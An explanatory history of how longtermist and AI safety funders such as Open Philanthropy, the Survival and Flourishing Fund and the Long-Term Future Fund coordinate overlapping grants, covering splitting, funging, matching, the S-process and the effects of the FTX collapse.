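# How Longtermist and AI Safety Funders Coordinate Their Grants

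## Why donors wait for one another, and the first rules against it (2014 to 2016)

A small group of philanthropic funders pays for much of the nonprofit work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. They also support other longtermist projects, meaning those focused on the long-term future. They share many applicants. When two funders like the same project, each has a reason to hope the other will pay for it, and since 2014 they have tried several rules for deciding who does.

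Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

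The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, mostly to organisations that work on existential risk from AI. Its first round, in late 2019, came to about $2 million, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2025 it gave about $34 million to 89 organisations, with 86% of the money going to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled gifts from the public and made small grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds, which housed it, counted more than 820 grants between 2017 and the announcement of its closure in August 2026. Those grants totalled just under $35 million, about as much as SFF gave in 2025.

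The first attempts at a rule came from global health. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends a short list of charities to the public, and became an independent organisation in June 2017, as GiveWell (2017) recounts. Until then, GiveWell's staff advised both Good Ventures, which had billions of dollars to give, and ordinary donors with a few hundred, so they had to work out how much of the funding each should leave to the other.

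### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, considering the same charity. The charity has a funding gap of $X, meaning it could make good use of that much more money, and each donor would pay the full amount if necessary. If Alice learns that Bob intends to pay, her best choice is to give nothing to the charity and spend her money elsewhere, since Bob will close the gap anyway. Bob reasons the same way about Alice. So neither wants to reveal a plan first, and each tries to wait longer than the other.

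Suppose X is $1 million and each donor has exactly $1 million. Alice values $1 million given to the shared charity at 10, to her own second choice at 6, and to Bob's second choice at 2. Bob's values mirror hers. If Bob pays for the shared charity and Alice funds her second choice, the total value to her is 16. If she pays and Bob funds his second choice, the total is 12. If they split the gap, each has $500,000 left for their second choices, and her total is 14 (10 for the shared charity, 3 for her second choice, and 1 for his). If both hold out so long that the shared charity gets nothing, her total is 8.

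If Alice announces first, she settles for 12 and gives up any chance of 16. She cares about the counterfactual effect of her gift, the difference between what happens if she gives and what would have happened otherwise. If Bob would have paid anyway, her million adds nothing to the shared charity and instead frees a million of Bob's money for a project she thinks poorly of. The two donors' totals add up to 28 whether one pays or they split, but only 16 if both hold out. On these numbers, splitting is no more efficient than letting one donor pay, but it is a fair bargain that both can accept in advance, which removes the reason to wait.

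GiveWell recommended that Alice and Bob be honest and split the cost, paying $X/2 each. In a comment on the post, Michelle Hutchinson suggested that one donor could instead fund the shared charity, and the two could then choose the best use of the remaining money together. This requires similar values and some trust in each other's judgement, and she granted that similar values were a strong assumption.

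In practice, the problem was timing. Good Ventures expected to give slightly more than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined, and individuals do most of their giving in December. Good Ventures could have waited until January and then brought every charity to exactly the total GiveWell thought best. But then an individual who preferred one recommended charity to another could not have influenced which ended up with more. Good Ventures therefore announced its grants before the giving season began. GiveWell also decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised. It planned to post a notice only once a charity looked sure to raise as much as it could use.

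In a harder case the same year, a donor privately told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats people for parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million. The donor, who preferred SCI to GiveWell's other recommendations, would have set the limit at $8.3 million.

If GiveWell had counted the whole million towards its target, it would have steered that much less of other people's money to SCI, which would have ended up with about $6.3 million, just as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had instead kept quiet until the season was over, GiveWell would have reached its target from other sources and the million would have come on top, for a total of $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at the midpoint, $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. The gift raised SCI's income by half a million dollars and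 left the other half million available for other charities.

GiveWell took this midpoint between the two totals that secrecy by one side or the other could have produced, so the donor's ideal of $8.3 million was not part of the calculation. David Barry, another commenter, instead averaged the two sides' ideal targets, weighted by the money behind each ($3.3 million for GiveWell's side, $1 million for the donor), and got nearly the same answer, about $6.77 million. But under his formula, a donor who named an ideal of $25 million would have raised the target by $4.35 million with a gift of $1 million. Under GiveWell's method, the donor had nothing to gain from exaggerating. It was still a one-off settlement between two parties who could talk to each other, and GiveWell said of its answers generally that "we're largely improvising".

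### Funging, matching and splitting

There were too many individual donors to talk with, and by late 2015 the sums had grown. Good Ventures could have given GiveWell's top charities anything from nothing to more than $100 million. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), co-founder Holden Karnofsky sorted the available policies into three kinds.

Funging (from "fungible") means cutting one's own grant because someone else has given. Good Ventures could do this by waiting until February and filling whatever gaps remained. Every charity would get its full amount, at the lowest immediate cost to Good Ventures, but an individual's gift would only reduce what Good Ventures paid. Karnofsky thought most individuals would never notice, but he objected because he did not want GiveWell's advice to appeal only to people who misunderstood it.

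Matching creates the opposite incentive. Good Ventures would give a dollar for each dollar from individuals, so every gift would count double. But Good Ventures would lose control over how much it gave and to which charities. If individuals gave little, or favoured the weaker charities, it would have to do the same.

Splitting means that a large donor commits in advance to a fixed share of the funding gap, whatever anyone else does. Each dollar an individual gives then adds a full dollar to the recipient's funding. For this to work, the large donor has to choose the share on principle. If the share depends on a forecast of other people's giving, the large donor is still funging, because it would give more if others were expected to give less.

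The table compares what happens when small donors give $3 million versus $2 million to a charity with a $10 million funding gap.

| Large donor's policy | Large donor gives | Charity receives in total | Effect of the extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funging (fills what remains) | $8m, falling to $7m | $10m either way | None |
| Matching (one for one) | $2m, rising to $3m | $4m, rising to $6m | $2m |
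| Splitting (half the gap) | $5m either way | $7m, rising to $8m | $1m |

Karnofsky chose splitting, with an exception for the most valuable funding gaps. GiveWell first added up the gaps it thought someone must fill, which came to $24.9 million. It then added up a wider set of gaps that were suitable for individual donors and clearly better to fill than giving cash to very poor people. Good Ventures would give either all of the first sum or half of the second, whichever was greater. Half of the second was greater, at about $44.4 million, so the wider set totaled roughly $89 million. The money went to the gaps in order of priority until it ran out.

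All of these were global health charities, and Good Ventures dropped the rule in 2016. While in force, the rule left about $44 million of good opportunities to other donors, who GiveWell expected would give only about $15 million by the end of January. Karnofsky accepted this shortfall because he thought the alternative would be worse over time. If Good Ventures filled every gap, GiveWell would have to stop recommending its best charities to the public, and public donations, which he expected to grow, would decline instead.

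The following spring he took the problem to S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. Ali had not come across splitting before, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), but he found it defensible. It spares the large donor from negotiating with each small one. It also lets the large donor move first, instead of everyone moving at once, so the others can see a definite sum left to raise. Ali compared it to a "1/n rule", under which each of n people who cannot confer does 1/n of a job, since the job gets done if everyone follows the rule. He expected funging to cause trouble, but slowly, because people in experiments take a while to respond to a change in incentives. He guessed that donors might need a couple of years to realise that their gifts made no difference.

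He also notes that many people give for the "warm glow" of having contributed, or to look generous. This weakens the case against funging a little, because such donors may keep giving even when a foundation offsets their whole gift. Funging does more damage when more donors care about the consequences of their gifts, and GiveWell's readers probably care about them more than most donors do.

The conversation also produced a compromise. Good Ventures would pay 50% of each gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of the remainder, for instance by paying half of it or by bringing each charity to 80% of its full gap. In the $10 million example, if small donors gave $2 million, Good Ventures would pay half of the remaining $3 million, and the charity would receive $8.5 million in total. If small donors gave $3 million, the total would be $9 million, so their extra $1 million would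 raise the charity's funding by only $500,000.

Under the 80% version, donations have a less even effect. If small donors give $2 million, a $1 million top-up brings the total to $8 million. If they give $3 million, there is no top-up and the total is still $8 million. Their third million adds nothing to the total, while a fourth would count in full. A donor in December cannot know which case applies, because even though GiveWell would have published the formula in advance, the donor would not know how much everyone else will give.

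### Gaps that carry over

Splitting rests on the claim that a small donor's dollar adds a dollar to what the charity receives. Carl Shulman, who consulted for GiveWell, pointed out that this holds for a single season but can fail over several. If a charity does not fill its gap this year, it may well return with the same need next year. If a large donor then pays half of what remains, last year's small gifts will have reduced that donor's payment.

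Suppose a charity needs $80 million, and the need neither expires nor grows. The large donor pays half of whatever remains at the start of each year. Compare a world without small gifts with one in which small donors give $8 million at the end of the first year.

| Year | Large donor pays, no small gifts | Large donor pays, after the $8m gift | Share of the small gift offset so far |
|---|---|---|---|
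| 1 | $40m | $40m | 0% |
| 2 | $20m | $16m | 50% |
| 3 | $10m | $8m | 75% |
| 4 | $5m | $4m | 87.5% |

After four years the charity has $75 million without the small donors and $76 million with them, so their $8 million has added $1 million. How quickly their effect shrinks depends on how often the large donor recalculates. In Shulman's extreme case, the large donor recalculates every day in December. If the gap starts at $1 billion, that donor alone reduces it to less than fifty cents by New Year's Eve, so daily splitting is practically the same policy as full funging.

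Real needs do lapse. If a village goes without bed nets for a year, nobody can supply that year's protection afterwards. A small donor's gift has a lasting effect to the extent that it meets needs that would have lapsed before the large donor met them. If each year a share x of unmet need lapses and the large donor pays for half of the rest, the lasting effect of a dollar is 2x/(1+x). With 10% lapsing, $100 from a small donor does about $18 of additional good. With 25% it does $40, and with 50% about $67.

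GiveWell had already written in 2014 that a gift might lower Good Ventures' grant in a later year, but it called the link "very indirect and rough", because circumstances change and Good Ventures gave in round numbers. That reasoning is fair for a donor who sets each year's grant by judgement, but weaker for one who applies a fixed percentage to a measured gap, because the formula removes the roughness that protected small donors from having their gifts offset. An early gift can also enlarge the later gap, since a young charity that raises more this year may be able to use more next year. Shulman accepted that point and suggested some fixes, such as splitting only the newly added part of each gap, though this would give a large donor less control over how much each charity received.

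The halving ended early at GiveWell's charities, because a year later Good Ventures stopped tying its total to the size of their gaps. The reason had little to do with coordination. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) suspected that the "last dollar", the money Good Ventures would spend at the very end, might do more good than a gift to the top charities now. He described four scenarios, each with a 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as a dollar given to those charities. The chance that at least one of them holds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the last dollar did no good otherwise, its expected value would be 34% of five, or about 1.7 times that of a dollar to the top charities. In one of the four scenarios, some outstanding cause, such as AI risk or pandemic preparedness, could absorb billions of dollars, although he had so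 far seen few places to give in AI.

On its own, this was a reason to cut the top charities' grant to a minimum. But Karnofsky recommended $50 million, close to the previous year's level, largely to avoid changing policy abruptly because of a guess that could easily change. He kept splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems elsewhere. He also regretted spending nearly all his thinking time on coordination when the value of the last dollar mattered more.

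### Fair shares and bargaining power

The sharpest criticism of the 50% rule was that it was stingy. Ben Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, a series of blog posts, read it as a bargaining position. If Good Ventures promised to fill every gap, other donors could withdraw and spend on their own favourites, and Good Ventures would have lost its leverage. Hoffman compared this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. But Good Ventures and the other donors would face the same choice every year, and in a repeated game players often do better by cooperating first and retaliating only if the other side defects. Hoffman asked, "Why assume everyone else is eager to shirk?" He wanted Good Ventures to fund the charities fully and to survey past donors to see whether they were shirking.

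A commenter under Hoffman's *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, an early 2017 summary of the series, responded with a version of the Alice and Bob example. If two donors both like X but have different second choices, neither would pay for X alone under full cooperation. Hoffman replied that Good Ventures need not pay everything at the start. It could give the amount it expected others to leave unfilled, fill gaps as donations came in, or even wait until giving season was over. Any excess could reduce the following year's gap. This is hard to tell apart from funging, with the carry-over effect added on purpose. It would keep the charities fully funded, but it would work as a cooperative gesture only if small donors did not mind having their donations offset.

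Hoffman also calculated fair shares, separately from the bargaining argument. Good Ventures drew on about $10 billion, or $500 million a year over twenty years, while GiveWell's other donors gave its charities about $40 million in 2015. In proportion to those sums, Good Ventures' share would be 500/540, or about 93%. Hoffman allowed that 2015 had been an unusually good year for publicity, and settled on "well in excess of 80%". He then calculated what an individual donor would owe. A gift of about $50 million was a tenth of what Good Ventures could spend in a year, so at the same rate someone who earned $80,000 and gave away $8,000 would owe these charities at most $800. He guessed that most of GiveWell's donors already gave more than that.

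However, the 93% estimate is based on comparing everything Good Ventures could give to any cause with what other people actually gave to a handful of charities. Hoffman knew the estimate was rough and suggested surveying donors about their whole charity budgets.

Karnofsky addressed the same issue in a reply under *GiveWell and partial funding*, the copy of Hoffman's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and time. He expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything. Basing Good Ventures' share on current giving would reward donors for holding back, which he wanted to avoid. He thought 50% was within the range of a fair long-run split, and he chose such a round number partly because it was plainly arbitrary. Nobody could suspect him of fitting it to a forecast, which made the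 commitment easier to believe. He also disagreed that splitting was a hostile move. He had tried to approximate the deal that an open, friendly negotiation with individual donors would have reached if one had been possible.

The two men disagree mostly about where the small donors' money would have gone if Good Ventures had paid for everything. If it would have gone to something nearly as good, full funding was the better policy, and the gaps left open in 2015 were a needless loss. Karnofsky believed it would have gone to much weaker uses. He wrote that under full funding Good Ventures' own dollars would have done slightly more good and other people's dollars less, and "we guessed that the latter outweighed the former". He had made that guess in a hurry, and he leaned towards the choice he could still undo. Full funding might have been hard to reverse, because he feared it would set a lasting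 pattern in which other donors left a cause as soon as Good Ventures entered it.

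## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulation and the Long-Term Future Fund's growth (2017 to 2022)

By early 2017 Open Philanthropy was also making grants to AI safety groups, and there it had another reason not to pay for everything, because a group that gets nearly all its money from one funder is in trouble if that funder leaves. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking* (2017) that Open Philanthropy typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding. To stay within that limit, it sometimes filled a group's funding gap only until it had matched all the other donors combined.

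Suppose a group could use $4 million. Under this rule, Open Philanthropy matches other donors' gifts dollar for dollar until they have given $2 million and the two together fill the gap. After that, each further dollar from them lowers Open Philanthropy's grant by a dollar (full funging). Muehlhauser worried that some donors might "front-run us", giving early to raise the match, while others might "wait us out" so that the gap looked larger when Open Philanthropy came to fill it. He listed the problem as an open research question.

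Open Philanthropy applied the 50% figure loosely. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, aiming to support about half of MIRI's annual budget, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). In 2019 it added about $2.65 million over two years. It based that amount on the combined judgments of a committee and gave no target share, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

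Karnofsky later said that going above 50% had only ever made him nervous. Open Philanthropy paid more than half of many groups' budgets, and sometimes 95%, so it had no fixed limit for AI safety grantees. Sometimes it estimated how much all longtermist donors had available for a group and paid in proportion to its own share of that money, often about two thirds. This resembles Hoffman's fair share, except that Open Philanthropy counted what other donors could give, so they could not raise its share by holding back.

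### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several outside advisers, called recommenders, to value the same applications, and software turns their answers into grants. The method is called the S-process, short for "simulation process". SFF's giving reached $20 million in 2021, then fell to $16 million in 2022, according to Longterm Wiki.

A round begins with applications and a panel of recommenders. For a 2021 round that distributed $9.6 million, Tallinn chose six recommenders, partly at random, mixing newcomers with returning members. One recommender, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, described the round in detail.

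Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function, a curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do. In 2021 they set three things: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the curve bends between those points. They could also assign value to an imaginary applicant called "hold", which meant keeping the money for a later round.

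The recommenders then meet to discuss the applications, choosing topics by approval voting, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, the funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to determine how much money each one directs. In the 2021 round, the most favoured recommender directed about twice as much as the least favoured.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the algorithm cycles through the recommenders, using each person's curves to decide where the next money should go. In 2021, each turn allocated $1,000 to whichever applicant the recommender thought could do the most good with it, given what everyone had already allocated. The turns continued until the money ran out. The funder can make final adjustments and may also make grants that the process did not recommend.

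If a recommender leaves the curve as a straight line, an applicant can get more money simply because the recommender thinks it could use more. Suppose the recommender values an applicant's first dollar at 10 and thinks the applicant could use at most $200,000. After $100,000, the next dollar is worth 5. If other applicants offer 5 per dollar, the money now goes to them, and the first applicant ends up with $100,000. If the recommender thinks the applicant could use $400,000, the applicant gets $200,000. Mowshowitz concluded that applicants should ask for a lot of money and have a credible story about how they would spend it. Recommenders could correct for this by bending the curve, but he thought the corrections fell well short.

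The algorithm gives turns only to the recommenders in a round, so SFF has to account for money from elsewhere separately. In 2023 Tallinn was the largest funder of both SFF's round and a parallel round called Lightspeed Grants, which had different recommenders but many of the same applicants. SFF set its grant amounts after Lightspeed did and took Lightspeed's amounts into account, to avoid overfunding groups that had applied to both. This is funging, but it did little harm to Tallinn's incentives, since most of the money in both rounds was his.

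### Hiding a shared favourite

The S-process does not remove the giver's dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob are now recommenders with $100,000 each. They share a first choice, which needs $100,000. Their second choices differ, and each could also use $100,000. For simplicity, every dollar up to those limits is equally useful.

| What they enter | Shared choice gets | Alice's second choice gets | Bob's second choice gets |
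|---|---|---|---|
| Both rank honestly | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Only Alice hides her interest | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Both hide their interest | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If Alice and Bob are both honest, taking turns means they split the cost of the shared choice equally, which is what GiveWell had recommended in 2014. If Alice ranks the shared choice last, Bob pays for all of it and her own favourite gets $50,000 more. As in the earlier example of the two donors, hiding support for the shared choice helps only when the other person doesn't do it too.

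Oliver Habryka, who built the S-process, described this kind of gaming in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, a charitable funding platform. A recommender may avoid ranking an organisation highly because they expect others to fund it first. Habryka argued that the funder should decide last. The funder can then read the recommenders' reasoning, look for signs of gaming, and send more money through the people who reasoned well.

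His second reason was that the funder can see which grants another $1 million would produce before committing it, because the recommenders have already said what they would do with a wide range of budgets. This requires much less trust than setting up a foundation and hiring someone to run it, and the funder can easily leave. In Habryka's example, a funder arrives expecting to give $2 million, is unimpressed by the reasoning, and gives $200,000 or nothing.

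Moving last only partly protects a funder against gaming. A low ranking may reflect honest disagreement rather than gaming, and a funder who delegates to save time may not look closely enough to tell which. The meetings probably help, since a recommender who has praised a project to the group will find it awkward to rank it near the bottom.

Mowshowitz found plenty of chances to be strategic, most obviously near the end, when the recommenders could see roughly where the money would go and how changing their curves would move it. Several recommenders often wanted to fund the same group, and whoever paid for it had less left for other priorities. The temptation was strongest when another recommender wanted to fund something Mowshowitz thought harmful. When Alice hides her interest in the table's example, she also takes $50,000 away from Bob's second choice, which she might count as a benefit.

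He decided to follow the spirit of the process and believed that the others did too. A recommender who behaved badly could also expect the funder to cut their share or not invite them back. But this is one participant's impression of one round, and that round had unusually plentiful money. He thought that any of the six, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good projects. A recommender gains less from getting a colleague to fund a shared favourite when the next project on the list is barely worth funding.

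He suggested that the process first fund any project that most of the recommenders would fund if each were handing out the whole budget alone, and then divide the remaining money among them. With only two recommenders this would not help much, because either could hide their interest and break the majority. In a group of six where five want to fund the project, four would still be a majority if one hid their interest.

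### One enthusiast is enough

SFF says the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. This happens because the recommenders take turns. For example, if one of six recommenders values a small project at 10 per dollar and the others value it at nothing, its average is 1.7. If all six value a second small project at 5, its average is three times as high. But if each recommender has enough projects worth more than 5 to use up their budget, the first project gets its money and the second gets none.

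The method is therefore good at finding unusual projects that a committee would reject, but it can leave a solid organisation underfunded if it is nobody's favourite. A large budget reduces the problem because recommenders get further down their lists. In 2021 money was so plentiful that an applicant mostly needed to convince only one person that funding it was better than doing nothing.

SFF later added a partial remedy, described in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A simulated recommender averaged everyone's value functions with equal weight and directed $1.69 million of the round's $19 million in recommendations. The Future Society ($97,000), Pour Demain ($70,000) and History Lab ($27,000) got recommendations only from this average and none from the three panels of human recommenders.

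Averaging recommenders' numbers raises a separate problem because it requires a common scale. Mowshowitz pointed out that one person's numbers bear no clear relation to another's. He thought the true differences between applicants spanned orders of magnitude, yet nobody entered numbers that far apart, so the figures were mostly useful as rankings. Without a common scale, a recommender could also gain influence by writing larger numbers. Taking turns avoids these problems because it relies only on each person's own comparisons.

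Reliance on a single enthusiast also makes it easier for a harmful project to get money. This is an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group decides because any member can act alone. If each of six recommenders has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Discussion lowers that figure, and in 2021 the recommenders dropped several projects after others warned about them. But they had little time, and usually only one person investigated an organisation, for a few hours. Some groups received six- or seven-figure grants on thin evidence.

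The algorithm treated a recommender who thought a project mediocre almost the same as one who thought it dangerous. At first, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list, although the applicant would still get the money. The six recommenders unanimously gave up this right because not using it would have looked like approval. Mowshowitz wanted recommenders to be able to enter negative values that everyone would see. The announcements now put an asterisk beside a grant for each recommender who wants to disown it publicly. In 2024, a recommended grant of $119,000 to the Charter Cities Institute had two asterisks.

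### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund overlapped less with the large funders, because it made grants that were too small or too early for most of them. It was one of the first longtermist grantmakers to support individuals regularly. Its grantees included Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In its 2024 round, SFF recommended $639,000 for the same programme, by then called MATS Research. If a small fund tests new projects and larger funders take over those that do well, neither has much reason to wait for the other.

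In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund took applications in three rounds. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, replaced the rounds with rolling applications, so people could apply for almost anything at any time. She believed this gave the fund access to good projects that other funders never saw.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3m | about $38,000 |
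| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1m | about $35,000 |

The average grant size hardly changed, so nearly all of the growth came from making more grants. The fund also approved 30% of applications in the later period, up from 16% in 2020. It is unclear from the totals whether the applications had improved or the fund had become more willing to approve them.

The people running it did not have much more time. Fund managers typically worked three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer, but some waited far longer. Bergal eventually encouraged people with urgent requests to apply to other funders as well. This was sensible advice for applicants, but it meant that more applications went to several funders at once.

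She also stopped requiring detailed reports on grants, and later allowed some grants to stay off the public record. She thought these changes helped the fund make more and better grants, but they also made it harder for other funders to know which projects already had money.

The Long-Term Future Fund depended partly on larger funders. In 2023 SFF's round recommended $564,000 for it and Lightspeed Grants about $198,000, together about a twelfth of what the fund had given away in the year to March 2023. People who had worked on the fund also hoped to make it more independent of Open Philanthropy, where Bergal had her main job. When a large funder pays a smaller one to make grants, the two no longer need to negotiate over each project. An individual donor then has to consider whether a gift to the smaller fund, rather than to a particular project, will lead the large funder to give that fund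 less.

### Whether small donors still mattered

By late 2021 that question applied to almost any longtermist donation. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $50 billion to effective altruism. Many people concluded that the large funders were funding all the good opportunities.

Todd disagreed. Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. If a small donor gave the centre $1,000, he argued, either the centre would have $1,000 more, or Open Philanthropy would give it $1,000 less and spend the money on another longtermist project. In both cases the gift would do about as much good as Open Philanthropy's last $1,000. So although funging is usually seen as a problem, a donor who trusts the large funder's judgement loses little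 when their gift is offset.

But Todd's argument holds only if the large funder spends the money it saves. A pseudonymous critic replied that this depends on how Open Philanthropy sets its budget. If it gives away a fixed sum each year, Todd is right. If it funds every project above some standard, or every good project that its staff have time to assess, then $1,000 saved at the Berkeley centre goes unspent. The critic thought the limit was staff time, and noted Todd's estimate that the community was giving away only about 1% of its available money a year. Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger had similarly told Rob Wiblin, in the interview *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, that its longtermist team was spending well below its budget because it did not know where to put the money.

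The critic asked why anyone should think a project is good if Open Philanthropy doesn't fund it, and why anyone should add more money if it does.

Todd answered that more money, from any source, would lower Open Philanthropy's standard, as the large donors came to accept slightly weaker projects over the following years. In his invented example, the first $1 billion spent on a problem produces 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion produces 100, and the $100 billion after that produces 10. Donors with $10 billion between them have used up the best opportunities and most of the second group. Another $1 million from small donors still produces 100 units per dollar, about half the average of 190 for the money before it. Another $10 billion would average only 19. In this example, a new billionaire lowers the value of a small gift, but not to zero.

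Their disagreement was largely about timing. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was holding money back because it expected to find much better projects as its staff and the field grew. One commenter found this hard to believe for AI. If powerful AI might arrive within a few decades, saved money could be spent too late to affect how it turns out. Todd's argument depends on the saved money eventually going to something about as good, which is doubtful on short timelines.

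There was also some direct evidence that funding gaps remained. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that did some longtermist work, was trying to raise about $5.4 million by the end of 2022 and thought it could use up to $12.9 million. Its development director said that major funders had several times given it only 25% to 50% of what it requested. By the critic's test, the shortfall would be a sign that the rest wasn't worth funding. But funders who avoid paying for more than a certain share of a budget will leave gaps even at groups they like, and outsiders can't tell the two cases apart.

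The two sides gave small donors fairly similar advice. Both recommended looking for opportunities that a large funder would miss, such as a promising person the donor happened to know or a grant too small to justify a foundation's paperwork. The critic also favoured ideas too strange or embarrassing for a large foundation. A representative of EA Funds replied that it was happy to fund strange ideas that made sense, and could refer others to private donors. The representative thought that anyone giving less than $500,000 a year should simply donate to EA Funds.

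## Shortage, matching and a dispute over withdrawn money (late 2022 to 2024)

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had quickly become one of the largest longtermist donors. Through the FTX Future Fund, he had tested new ways to give away money at scale that year, such as an open call for applications and budgets from which other people could make grants. The fund's staff resigned together. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its grant commitments.

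FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations connected with AI, according to a New York Times count cited in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. But $500 million of that went to the AI developer Anthropic, and the Future Fund had earmarked only about $30 million for AI safety. The larger loss was the money people had expected later. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that Open Philanthropy had predicted, very wrongly, that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. The fund's collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half.

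By default, Open Philanthropy assumes that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total spent on a field. If expected spending falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, the next dollar does twice as much good, because better projects are going without money. This gave the remaining funders a reason to give more. But Open Philanthropy's available assets had fallen by about half during 2022, and its first response was to pause most new longtermist grants. It lifted the pause early in 2023 and helped some of the stranded grantees, but it also raised its standard for grants.

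Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue near Oxford, when FTX's commitments made money look abundant. Under the higher standard, it later asked the owner to sell. Berger did not think the change of mind was a big problem in itself. He argued that if all of a funder's grants still looked good after expected funding halved, the funder had been too cautious before.

Open Philanthropy also lacked the staff to fill the gap. Its grantmaking on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of people working on it had only doubled. Its spending in this area barely rose in 2023, even though it believed the opportunities had improved.

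### Two dollars for every one

The shortage also affected the Long-Term Future Fund, which was closely tied to Open Philanthropy. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy. So did Max Daniel, who chaired its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism community. Their supervisor at Open Philanthropy, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed both funds and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds. In 2022, Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money and 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's.

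In August 2023 Parikh announced that EA Funds would separate from Open Philanthropy. He hoped this would bring more perspectives into grantmaking, make small projects less reliant on one funder, and leave people freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. EA Funds could also support work that Open Philanthropy found unpromising, and each organisation would be less exposed if the other damaged its reputation. Both chairs would step down, and Parikh would report to a board member from outside Open Philanthropy.

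Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a six-month match, under which it would give $2 for every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million per fund. The fund manager Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch (2023), explained that under the old arrangement, another dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less.

The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to spend $1 million a month. Parikh expected about $120,000 a month in donations, which matching would triple to $360,000, leaving a shortfall of $640,000. He calculated that another $213,000 a month from the public would close the gap once matched.

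That calculation left out the cap. Over six months, the expected $720,000 and the extra $1.27 million come to about $2 million, but Open Philanthropy would match only the first $1.75 million. The fund would have ended up with about $5.5 million, half a million short of its target. Linch allowed for this in the appeal, which raised the target to $6.2 million by adding $200,000 for running costs. Linch asked the public for $2.7 million to go with Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million.

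Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably have spent the matching money on other longtermist grants anyway, so each matched dollar added one dollar to the field and redirected two from those grants. Suppose a donor thinks the Long-Term Future Fund does 10 units of good per dollar and Open Philanthropy's other grants do 8. Giving $1 then achieves 10 + 2 × (10 − 8) = 14 units, rather than the 30 it would achieve if the matching money were new. If the donor rates the two equally, the match adds nothing. If the donor rates Open Philanthropy's other grants above 15, the gift does harm on balance, because redirecting $2 loses more than the donor's $1 gains.

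The offer therefore suited donors who thought the fund was a better grantmaker than Open Philanthropy. Zabel intended this, because she wanted to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and liked them. She warned against reading the match itself as a strong endorsement. Karnofsky had rejected matching in 2015 because it gave other donors control over where the large donor's money went, but this match was meant to give them some of that control.

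But Open Philanthropy did not want to give that control to another large funder. It excluded from the match any funder that gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or that seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field, about as much as SFF had given in 2021. Zabel feared that matching such gifts would make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors.

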